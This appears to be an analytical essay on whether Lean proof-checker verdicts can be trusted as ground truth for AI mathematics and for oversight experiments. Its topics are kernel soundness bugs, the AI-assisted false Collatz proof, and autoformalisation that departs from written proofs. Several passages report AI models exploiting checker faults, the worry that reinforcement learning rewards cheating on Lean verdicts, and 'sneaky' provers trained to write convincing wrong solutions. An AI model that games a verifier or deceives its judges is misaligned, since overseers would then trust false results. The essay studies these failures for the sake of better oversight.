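Three days later Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. The kernel was skipping a type check on part of certain nested data types, and an invalid expression was hidden there. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False and reported it.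 The developers had a fix within an hour. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), released the same day, confirms that this fault could be exploited even through Comparator.

An independent kernel should have rejected the file, and nanoda did check the part that the official kernel skipped. But the file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, because an unrelated bug made that version wrongly accept the hidden expression. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it, about a week before the report on the official kernel. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes at length from the Lean developers' postmortem. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. The official kernel's bug also affected lean4lean, because Carneiro's code for these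 data types is a port of the official code.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more faults, which the developers fixed in a patch on 21 August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes them:

- The stored results of earlier comparisons could make the kernel's answer depend on the order of the questions. OpenAI's agent built two exploits from this, and nanoda caught both.
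- The kernel's test for whether an expression is a proposition could give the wrong answer. The resulting false proof also passed nanoda, though the developers believe that lean4lean does not have the fault.
- A counter that Lean uses to manage memory could overflow, on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory. Kernels that don't run on Lean's own runtime, such as nanoda, were safe.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reported another kind of fault, which the security company found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. One of Lean's string functions gave a different answer when compiled than its logical definition did, which is enough to derive a contradiction. The fault was outside the kernel. A proof can use compiled code only by assuming the compiler is correct, and that assumption appears as an extra axiom. Comparator would therefore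 reject the proof, but a reader who looked only at Lean's blue checkmarks would be fooled.

The developers describe the Collatz fault as a mistake in the kernel's code, not a flaw in Lean's logic. They argue that independent kernels still work if users keep both programs up to date, because the Collatz file needed two distinct bugs. They also promised more testing and more independent kernels. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from 14 September, lists several new safeguards. For example, the kernel now rechecks some of the rules it generates for itself.

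The point about independent kernels is fair, but the August faults weaken it. A false proof that exploited the fault in the proposition test passed both the official kernel and nanoda without needing a second exploit. Counting the Collatz file, nanoda accepted false proofs built on two of the five faults.

### A wager on the next one

Two specialists in formal verification have made a public bet of $256 on whether an AI will seriously deceive Lean's users. One of them wins if somebody posts a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently significant result within a year. The proof must pass Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must look at it and take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw can be a bug or a misleading formal statement.

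The bettor who expects this to happen argues that AI companies have a strong incentive to use Lean's verdicts as training rewards, and that reinforcement learning has repeatedly produced models that cheat. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found the August faults because someone asked them to look or while trying to earn a reward. The Lean developers say adversarial testing found the faults, which suggests a deliberate search but doesn't prove there was one.

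His opponent, who programs Lean's internals for a living, also expects more bugs and more cheating models, but he is betting that people will notice them quickly. He argues that exploits tend to be brittle and that Lean offers many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. For example, if someone writes out the invalid declaration in the Collatz file as ordinary Lean source, Lean reports an error before the declaration reaches the kernel.

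He may well win, but that would do little to reassure someone who uses Lean to score thousands of answers. Two experts can spend two days on a famous conjecture, but nobody will spend that long on one of the thousands of proofs in an experiment or training run.

### What formal checking costs

Rechecking proofs takes little computing time. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* times each kernel on all of Mathlib, a file of 112 million lines. The official kernel needs 33.7 minutes, nanoda 16.0 minutes and the fastest entry 63 seconds. These figures come from counting processor instructions and assuming a fixed speed, so actual times will vary. Most of Lean's work is constructing the terms that the kernel checks. Lean (2024) put the kernel's share of the time needed to build Mathlib at about 4%.

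Writing formal proofs used to take a huge amount of work. Thomas Hales had already proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, when he began a project to formalise his proof in 2003. He estimated that the formalisation alone would take 20 person-years. The team finished in 2014, using older proof assistants.

AI has sharply cut the price of formal proofs, though it is hard to say by how much. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports roughly $2,000 of compute for ten new results with Lean proofs. Such figures can be misleading if they exclude failed attempts. On FrontierMath Erdős, Astra's two official successes cost $218 and $247, but a solution costs roughly $10,000 once the failures are included. All official and unofficial attempts together cost more than $220,000 for five solutions. Even so, $10,000 pays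 for at most a few weeks of a mathematician's time, and it covers both finding the proof and formalising it.

Experts must do some of the remaining work. Of the benchmark's 68 formal statements, 50 came from an existing library. AI translated the other 18 from ordinary mathematical language, and Bloom had to review each one.

### Lean's verdict as ground truth

How much an experimenter can rely on Lean depends on the source of the wrong answers. If the AI makes a mistake while trying to prove the theorem, the kernel will almost certainly reject the proof. The August faults, for instance, required deliberately constructed input. When the only errors are honest mistakes, Lean's result is about as good as ground truth gets, at least for the formal statement.

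A dishonest prover is different because it may search for bugs. Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one hostile proof in a thousand. If their failures are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million, but a dishonest prover will look for a proof that fools both. The Collatz file was such a proof. Running several kernels still helps because it makes the search harder, especially if their authors wrote them from scratch instead of porting the official code. An experimenter can also keep the choice of kernels secret from the prover.

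Experimenters can also revise their results after a kernel bug is fixed. They can recheck a stored proof with the kernels after every patch, which takes a few minutes of computing. If an exploit that fools every kernel today fails next year, they can correct the score of any judge they wrongly marked down for rejecting it. A company that uses Lean's verdicts as training rewards cannot undo its mistakes so easily, because by the time someone fixes the bug, training has already reinforced the exploit and the model may have learned to look for others.

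Lean is much less informative when it doesn't accept a proof, because the claim may be false or the model may be unable to formalise a correct argument. To label a claim wrong, experimenters need an accepted proof of its negation. In the official FrontierMath Erdős run, Astra produced an accepted proof or disproof of only two of the 68 conjectures within budget. An experiment scored by Lean will therefore favour questions that current provers can settle, in areas that Mathlib covers well. Judges may find those questions easier than the ones the experiment leaves out.

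## The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

People can read too much into an accepted proof even when the kernel has no faults. The most prominent case so far began on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and released a 166-page paper and a formal version in Lean.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

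∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

∇ · u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force such as stirring. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The alternative is blow-up, in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Clay's official statement gives four routes to the prize. Versions A and B ask for a proof that smooth flows last forever, while C and D ask for a proof that they can break down, and allow an outside force.

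OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof of C and D. In its construction, a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex forms that spirals inward and stretches until its speed becomes infinite, while its energy stays finite. The difficulty is keeping the force smooth. If you choose a flow that blows up and solve the equation for the force f, then f normally blows up too. In OpenAI's construction, the other terms of the equation become huge but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

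An internal model, which OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, found the proof. OpenAI ran many copies of it as agents that could message each other, and gave some groups versions A and B and others C and D. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, showed them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, reached a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. In *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary for Estonian public broadcasting, Port cites an estimate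 of at least $10 million for computing and electricity but doesn't say who made it.

### The reception

Mathematicians responded cautiously. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (10 September 2026) calls the announcement a milestone but says only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". A day later, according to Hindustan Times, Clay said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Clay's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted.

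OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reads this as doubt that a flow with an outside force meets Clay's criteria, but that seems unlikely because versions C and D explicitly allow one. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming blow-up in the separate case with no outside force. They had not yet released a data file that readers need to check a key step.

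### Three claims behind "verified in Lean"

When people say that Lean has verified OpenAI's proof, they may mean that the formal theorem has a valid proof, that the formal theorem matches the problem mathematicians meant, or that the written argument is correct. The evidence for each claim is different.

The validity of the formal proof has the best support. Lean accepted it, and the files are public, so anyone can repeat the check. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Comparator or an independent kernel. Both would be worth running, because an AI wrote the files with the aim of getting them accepted, and Lean's developers had patched three kernel faults only about two weeks earlier. But nobody has given a reason to suspect an exploit. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) sharply criticise the release in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* but accept that the Lean code shows the theorem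 to be correct.

Somebody has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses to confirm that the theorem is the right one. A small error could turn it into a much easier theorem. For example, if the statement required the force to be smooth only until the moment of blow-up, the trick of choosing a flow and solving for f would prove the theorem with almost no work, and Lean would accept the proof. Anders Hansen, the criticism's senior author, thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

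That is an informed opinion, but another recent proof has stronger support. On 20 November Alpöge also released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. A day later the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's library, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The proof has 17 million lines, but its length doesn't make the statement harder to read. OpenAI's proof seems to have no comparable certificate, and UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying the BBC, says that people have not verified it with the same confidence.

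The written argument has the weakest support. Mathematicians have been trying to follow it since September, and Campante writes in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* that Terence Tao has remarked on how hard it is to understand. OpenAI's repository describes the Lean files as formalisations of the results in the paper, but many readers assumed that the files also verified the written argument. The Next Web, for example, described them as a formalisation of the argument.

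### How a wrong proof becomes a correct one

The Lean files came from autoformalisation, in which an AI translates ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks called autoformalisation. In the first, people already have a faithful formal statement and a written proof, and the AI must produce any formal proof of that statement that Lean accepts. In the second, the AI must faithfully translate a whole text, including its definitions, intermediate results and arguments. Lean can verify success at the first task, but it cannot check whether a formal proof matches a written text.

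They illustrate the difference with a school-level theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra this "proof":

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0, since both factors are nonnegative.

The factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative for x < 1. They asked Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof, but it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is nonnegative for x ≥ −1.

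An AI translating a written proof into Lean uses the written proof as a guide and keeps revising its formal proof until Lean accepts it. If the written proof contains an error, the AI can succeed only by departing from it. That would be helpful if the user only wanted to know whether the theorem is true, but harmful if the user took Lean's acceptance as a sign that the written proof was right.

### Two mismatches in OpenAI's paper

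Bastounis and colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof also departs from the written one. One example is Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions of two variables that repeat in both directions, like a wallpaper pattern. An operator N takes the derivative of such a function in a fixed direction, and N⁻¹F is the function, with average zero, whose derivative in that direction is F. The lemma limits how large N⁻¹F and its derivatives can be. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. The two versions are

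paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that don't depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative of F.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. One can write F as a sum of waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k, with larger k for faster waves. The paper's count goes like this:

1. Inverting N can enlarge wave k by a factor of about |k|.
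2. Taking m derivatives enlarges it by a further |k|ᵐ.
3. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, wave k starts with a size of at most about |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾.
4. Multiplying these gives |k|⁻³ for each wave.

The number of waves at distance r from the origin grows in proportion to r, and each contributes about r⁻³, so together they contribute about r · r⁻³ = r⁻². These contributions have a finite sum over r, which gives the bound. The Lean proof instead uses a general lemma that requires |k|⁻⁴ for each wave, so it requires the extra derivative.

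The paper's count looks sound, so the stronger bound is probably true. The functions are also smooth, so the fifth derivative always exists. The mismatch is therefore probably harmless, but Lean did not check the paper's bound.

The other example comes from the proof that the blow-up is unavoidable. This proof is needed because another flow with the same start and the same force as the constructed one might stay smooth. The paper takes two solutions and shows that their difference, w, is zero. One step puts an upper limit on the effect of the pressure near the edge of a ball of radius R. In the paper, this limit depends on R and on B, a measure of the size of w near the ball. In the Lean version, it also depends on A, a measure of how steeply w changes there, and neither limit can easily be turned into the other.

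The arguments behind the two limits also differ. The paper cites a known theorem about certain operators on functions. The Lean proof uses only the easiest case of that theorem and covers the rest with an inequality that involves the slope of w. Astra may have taken this easier route because a Lean proof needs a formal proof of everything it relies on, including theorems that a mathematician could cite from a textbook.

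Bastounis and colleagues also gave each example to GPT-6 Astra, which described the discrepancies after about three minutes. Their prompts said they were already concerned about the passage in question, so this isn't a fair test of whether Astra would find such problems unprompted. They report that checking the examples by hand was slow and delicate. They expect OpenAI's separate Euler proof to contain similar mismatches but have not examined it closely.

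They do not say that the written Navier–Stokes proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked only the one that people can't read. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, complained in October that AI companies are doing only one part of the job.

### Does the impossibility theorem matter here?

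Bastounis and colleagues also claim that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument starts with an imaginary textbook whose author lists every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients in a certain number of variables, one of which is n. For a given equation, the author defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

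The remark is trivial if r exists, but r exists only if the equation has no solution for some n. The equation x + y − n = 0 has a solution for every n, namely x = n and y = 0, so there is no smallest n without one, and r is undefined. A faithful translator would have to refuse the passage. Lean could still easily accept an unfaithful translation, because its function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, which makes r equal to 1.

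To handle every such passage, the translator would have to decide for any equation whether a suitable n exists. No program can do this, even with a magic box that solves the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. The box could determine whether the equation has a solution for one particular n, but there are infinitely many n to check. Bastounis and colleagues make the decision as hard as they like by replacing "has no solution" with more complicated conditions.

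The theorem is correct, but it concerns only a translator that must give the right answer for every possible text. Similarly, programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop, even though no program can decide this for every program. A translator could also answer "I don't know", or ask the author to show that r exists before using it, as a human referee would. The example is difficult because a definition in it depends on an unsolved mathematical question, and in a research paper an author normally has to settle such questions before going on.

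This has little to do with OpenAI's paper. Both versions of Lemma 8.6 concern objects that certainly exist, and anyone who can read the notation can see that m + 4 differs from m + 5. The theorem is a good reason to distrust any company's promise of a perfect universal translator, but comparing a particular paper's text with its Lean code gives far better evidence of whether the two match.

### Formal statements with the wrong meaning

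A faulty translation does more damage when it affects the theorem itself. Lean gives many operations a default value or a convention that differs from ordinary usage, which makes such mistakes easy. Take the Erdős–Straus conjecture, which says that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, 4/n is the sum of three fractions 1/a, 1/b and 1/c. A careless translator might write:

```
∀ n : ℕ, 2 ≤ n → ∃ a b c : ℕ,
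  0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c ∧ 4 / n = 1 / a + 1 / b + 1 / c
```

This statement looks right but doesn't express the conjecture, because ℕ stands for the natural numbers, and Lean's division of natural numbers drops the remainder. Both 4/5 and 1/2 are therefore 0. If n is greater than 4, one can choose a = b = c = 2, and the equation becomes 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. The cases n = 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. A prover would prove this version in seconds, with no bug and no extra axiom. The fix is to tell Lean to treat these as fractions.

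People would probably catch that mistake, because a two-line proof of a famous conjecture looks suspicious. Subtler differences take an expert to spot. For example, some of the Erdős statements that AlphaProof Nexus resolved were variants or partial versions of the original problems.

A larger failure came in the spring of 2026, when Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing a library of about 500,000 lines and 45,000 verified declarations. Lean users looked through the library and objected, in a discussion that Bastounis and colleagues quote. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent examined the algebraic geometry folder and concluded that the AI had succeeded only with material that was already in Mathlib.

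These forum comments cover only parts of the library, so they don't give an error rate for the whole. They still suggest that this kind of review will be hard to automate. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful, and those systems missed errors that human experts noticed quickly.

### What Lean's verdict can score

OpenAI's agents reached their proof about 17 hours before Astra finished the Lean version, but the Lean version checks a different proof. This makes the gap less suitable than it looks for an oversight experiment in which judges read the written proof and decide whether to accept it, and Lean later supplies the withheld ground truth.

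Suppose an AI writes 100 proofs of true theorems, of which 70 are sound and 30 contain a serious error. Another AI formalises all 70 sound proofs, and it also repairs 12 of the flawed ones. If the experimenters label a written proof right whenever Lean accepts its formal version, they will label 82 proofs right and 18 wrong:

| | Lean accepts the formal version | No accepted version |
|---|---|---|
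| Sound written proofs | 70 | 0 |
| Flawed written proofs | 12 | 18 |

A perfect judge accepts the 70 sound proofs and rejects the other 30. The experimenters would count 12 of those rejections as mistakes and report a false-rejection rate of about 15% (12 of 82). A judge who overlooked the errors in exactly those 12 proofs would get a perfect score. A formaliser that repaired more of the flawed proofs would make the labels less accurate. If it repaired all 30, a judge who accepted every proof without reading it would also get a perfect score.

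Experimenters can avoid this by asking the judge whether the theorem is true. They can check the answer with Lean, provided that someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the theorem. But a judge could then be right for the wrong reasons, and the experiment would no longer measure how well judges find errors in an argument. To measure that, the experimenters need to know what errors the written proof contains. They could have experts grade each proof. They could also insert an error into a proof that experts have already checked, although a planted error may be easier to spot than one an AI makes while trying to be convincing.

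Software may eventually help compare a written proof with its formal version. Coquand (2026), in *Unit*, presents a small proof checker that reports which definitions it had to unfold at each step. A reader can compare this report with the definitions the written proof mentions. If the checker repeatedly unfolds definitions that the written proof never uses, the formal proof may use a different argument. Coquand offers this only as partial evidence, since an unexpected definition may be harmless bookkeeping, and a matching report does not rule out a different argument or a mistranslated statement.

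## Written proofs judged before a formal verdict exists

Mathematicians often have to decide whether to believe an AI's written proof before anyone has formalised it. They are then in the judge's position, reading an ordinary-language argument from a system that has just solved a problem they could not. A later Lean version can show whether the theorem was true, but it may not follow the written argument, as with Navier–Stokes.

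### The unit distance proof

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n pairs, because most points have four neighbours at that distance and each pair involves two points. A grid with spacing 1/√65 gives about 8n pairs, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so most points have 16 neighbours at distance 1. Erdős showed that the best spacing makes the number of pairs grow slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n.

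The construction starts from a regular array of points in a space made of f separate planes, so each point has a position in every plane. Many steps from one point of the array to another have length exactly 1 in all f planes at once. If you keep only one plane and discard the rest, the array flattens into a set of points in that plane, and each of those steps still joins two points at distance 1. Suppose the array has Aᶠ points and each has about Bᶠ such steps, after allowing for steps that lead outside the array. Then n = Aᶠ and

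pairs ≈ ½ · Aᶠ · Bᶠ = ½ · n^(1+δ), where δ = log B / log A.

As f grows, so does n, but δ stays the same as long as A and B stay fixed and B is greater than 1. Keeping A and B fixed is the hard part. The proof builds the arrays from number systems whose existence follows from work by Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s.

Somebody had to read the argument to check the disproof, because nobody could check it by drawing a set of points and counting. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which the explicit value of δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the paper's coauthors, later raised it to 0.014.

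Two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory. He writes that it "did not take long" to convince himself that the proof was correct. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI had given the model the problem two weeks before the announcement, so the outside checks and the nine mathematicians' companion paper were completed within those two weeks.

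However, not all nine could check the proof independently. Timothy Gowers says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the details, although he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal if asked for a quick opinion. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the checking went smoothly because a complete argument fits in a few pages and needs only early graduate-level number theory. He suspects people would have been less willing to spend time on the details of a somewhat longer proof.

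The readers also had an unusually good text. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to improve the exposition. Scientific American reports that no outside expert saw the model's original output. OpenAI had also run the model on a whole collection of Erdős problems and asked the experts about a success. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who contributed to the companion paper, warns that the result does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. The experts accepted one correct proof against a conjecture that most people in the field had believed, but this does not show how often they would accept an incorrect proof.

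### What the first Lean version covered

Kevin Buzzard first asked whether anyone had formalised the counterexample, and nobody had. His blog post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (Xena, 20 July 2026), which skybrian quotes at length, describes what followed. On 26 May the company Logical Intelligence told him that its AI system, Aleph Prover, had translated the whole paper into Lean. The company released the result two days later. It is 33,087 lines long, according to the company's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026).

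This version proved that the conjecture is false if two classical theorems are true. Both concern groups, which are algebraic structures that one can describe by generators and by relations between them:

- The Golod–Shafarevich inequality says that a finite group of a certain kind with d generators needs more than d²/4 relations.
- Shafarevich's bound limits the number of relations in groups that come from number systems.

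A group with many generators must be infinite if the bound keeps its number of relations at or below d²/4, where d is the number of generators. An infinite group supplies the endless sequence of number systems that the construction needs. Buzzard says the omitted number theory takes more than 100 pages to prove.

Both theorems are well established, so assuming them is reasonable, but their Lean statements also have to be correct. A prover might derive almost anything from a false assumption, and Lean would still accept the proof. Buzzard found errors in how Aleph Prover first stated the two theorems, and the system corrected them in a second round. Logical Intelligence then ran Comparator with two kernels, a check that could not have caught such errors.

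*Beyond the Library* (2026) reports another Lean version with the same two assumptions in 14,831 lines, less than half the length. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an attempt that failed. Its rules forbade the AI to assume any theorem, and Mathlib lacked most of the number theory. The AI therefore used a dummy record in place of a number system and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The code compiled and passed the automated checks but "proves nothing real". The run then stalled because later steps needed properties that the dummy did not have.

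A complete Lean version arrived on 26 June, more than five weeks after the judges' verdict on the written proof. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had steered GPT-5.6 Sol for three weeks to produce its 1.2 million lines, which assumed neither theorem.

"The conjecture is false" can mean two things. In *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, Morrison gives a formal statement that requires n^(1+δ) unit-distance pairs for a fixed δ. But Erdős's original formula allowed n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C, and a smaller improvement is enough to refute that. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* presents a Lean version of a one-page disproof by Levent Alpöge that establishes only this weaker result. If experimenters used that version to score judges of OpenAI's paper, they would have ground truth for a weaker claim than the one the judges had read.

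### How often written proofs are wrong

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a research agent that writes and revises proofs in ordinary language, offers better evidence about error rates. In December 2025 DeepMind ran it on 700 conjectures listed as open on Bloom's website of Erdős problems. The team could not have read every answer, so an AI first screened them and human experts then graded the survivors. In a forum discussion, *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026), Joseph Myers gives the totals as 137 fundamentally flawed solutions and 63 technically correct ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the study counted only 13 problems as addressed. The remaining 50 or so correct solutions apparently proved something other than what Erdős had meant to ask:

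| Experts' verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | about 50 | about 25% |
| Addressed the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, and the solutions to the other five seemed new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits Aletheia with only four autonomous solutions.

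More than two thirds of the solutions that passed the AI screen were wrong. The screen's false-acceptance rate is a different figure, the share of all wrong solutions that it passed. If the other 500 attempts all produced wrong solutions and the screen stopped every one, that rate was 137 of 637, or about 22%. Because correct proofs of open problems are so rare, a grader can stop most wrong proofs and still pass more wrong proofs than correct ones. Nobody can calculate the false-rejection rate without grading the solutions that the screen rejected.

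DeepMind considered using Lean in place of human graders but decided against it, partly because so little of the research literature exists in Lean, and partly because an expert would still have to decide whether a formal theorem matched Erdős's often loose wording. Kevin Barreto, who had formalised one of Aletheia's earlier proofs, says he pushed for autoformalisation but was turned down because of the effort of checking the statements. Lean could have helped separate the 137 flawed solutions from the 63 correct ones, as Myers points out, but it could not have separated the 13 from the other 50.

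First Proof, an exercise from early 2026, largely avoided that ambiguity. Mathematicians set ten questions from their own research that they had already solved, but whose solutions they had not published. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that experts judged about five solutions from an internal OpenAI model to be correct, while a majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia. With only ten questions, one changed verdict moves the success rate by ten percentage points. A majority vote can also pass a proof over an assessor's objection. Experts still had to read each submission, because knowing the right answer does not establish whether a different proof of it is sound. First Proof's organisers released their referee reports, which would let experimenters compare the faults a new judge finds with those the experts found.

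Human grading will be hard to scale up. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that AI systems are producing new proofs faster than the few people with the right skills can check them.

### An error that Buzzard missed

Experts also overlook mistakes in material they know. Buzzard wanted Lean code for finite flat group schemes as part of his project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. He gave classic papers on the topic to two AI models, Claude Fable and ChatGPT, which wrote an exposition together. Buzzard read it and passed it to Logos, a company whose tool turns such texts into Lean. The next day, Logos told him that one claim was false and that its tool had an explicit counterexample. The models had described a standard construction incorrectly, and Buzzard had not noticed.

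This is a single anecdote, and Buzzard was reading an exposition he had asked for, not refereeing a paper. The form of the objection impressed him. A critic that says it cannot follow a step leaves the judge to decide whether the step or the critic is at fault. A counterexample shows that the step is at fault, and the judge can check it without trusting the critic.

Buzzard was less willing to read the next AI proof he received. On 11 July another mathematician sent him a 12-page argument from GPT-5.6 Sol that answered a 60-year-old question from Alexander Grothendieck. Buzzard replied that he did not read informal mathematics written by AI and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had 1,076 lines of Lean written by Fable. He needed less than five minutes to confirm that the theorem used only standard definitions from Mathlib, that it stated the claimed result and that the proof compiled.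 When formalisation is this quick, an expert has little reason to judge the written proof.

### Training a prover to be checkable

Another way to help the judge is to train the AI to write proofs that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school arithmetic problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (July 2024). They had found that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder for people to follow.

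Their method uses a large model as the prover and a smaller one as the verifier, both from the GPT-4 family. The prover plays two roles. As a "helpful" prover it earns reward for solutions that are correct and that the verifier finds convincing. As a "sneaky" prover it earns reward for solutions that are wrong but convincing. Training goes in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using a balanced mix of solutions from provers of earlier rounds.
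2. The prover then trains against the new verifier in both roles.
3. The next verifier trains on a mix that includes the new prover's solutions, and the cycle repeats.

If the training works, the verifier learns to spot the sneaky prover's tricks, and the helpful prover learns to write in a way that the sneaky prover cannot easily imitate. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. The helpful prover remained less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

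The researchers also had people judge the solutions under a time limit. As training went on, people became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. This is encouraging because it suggests that a small model can stand in for a human reader during training. But the same training also produced a model that was better at deceiving people, so the benefit depends on whether developers can ensure that the model they deploy is in the helpful role.

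The experiment also differs greatly from research mathematics. The people could have solved the problems with more time, so the time limit created much of the capability gap. Training used the known answer to every problem to reward the prover and teach the verifier, which developers cannot do with open problems.

Later work has extended the idea more than it has tested it on hard proofs. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras applied a similar framework to debate in 2025. In *FindTheFlaws* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues ask what happens as problems get harder. If people become less accurate at judging the helpful prover, its correct arguments may be harder to follow, or it may have started to use plausible but wrong ones. Experimenters cannot tell which from a record of right and wrong verdicts, and would need to know where the errors in the arguments are.

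### Solutions with marked errors

FindTheFlaws is a collection of datasets for oversight experiments, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and Lojban, a constructed language. Each dataset contains questions with long worked solutions. Experts confirmed the correct solutions and recorded errors in the flawed ones. The mathematics set has 190 solutions written by language models to questions that require applying a theorem. The science set has 382 solutions that the annotators consider reliable, with flawed versions written by experts.

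Recchia and colleagues asked each model they tested to decide whether a solution was correct or flawed and, if it was flawed, to identify the error. A judge who rejects a flawed proof because of a harmless abbreviation and misses the real gap succeeds at the first task but fails the second. One of the programming subsets focuses on this problem, using arguments that correctly call a program right or wrong but misidentify its errors. The model has to explain what is wrong with each argument.

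Recchia and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4, whose scores varied widely. They suggest using models that do badly on a dataset to judge stronger ones. All of the tested models date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are poor evidence of what the best current models can do, but the weaker ones can still serve as the weak judges an oversight experiment needs.

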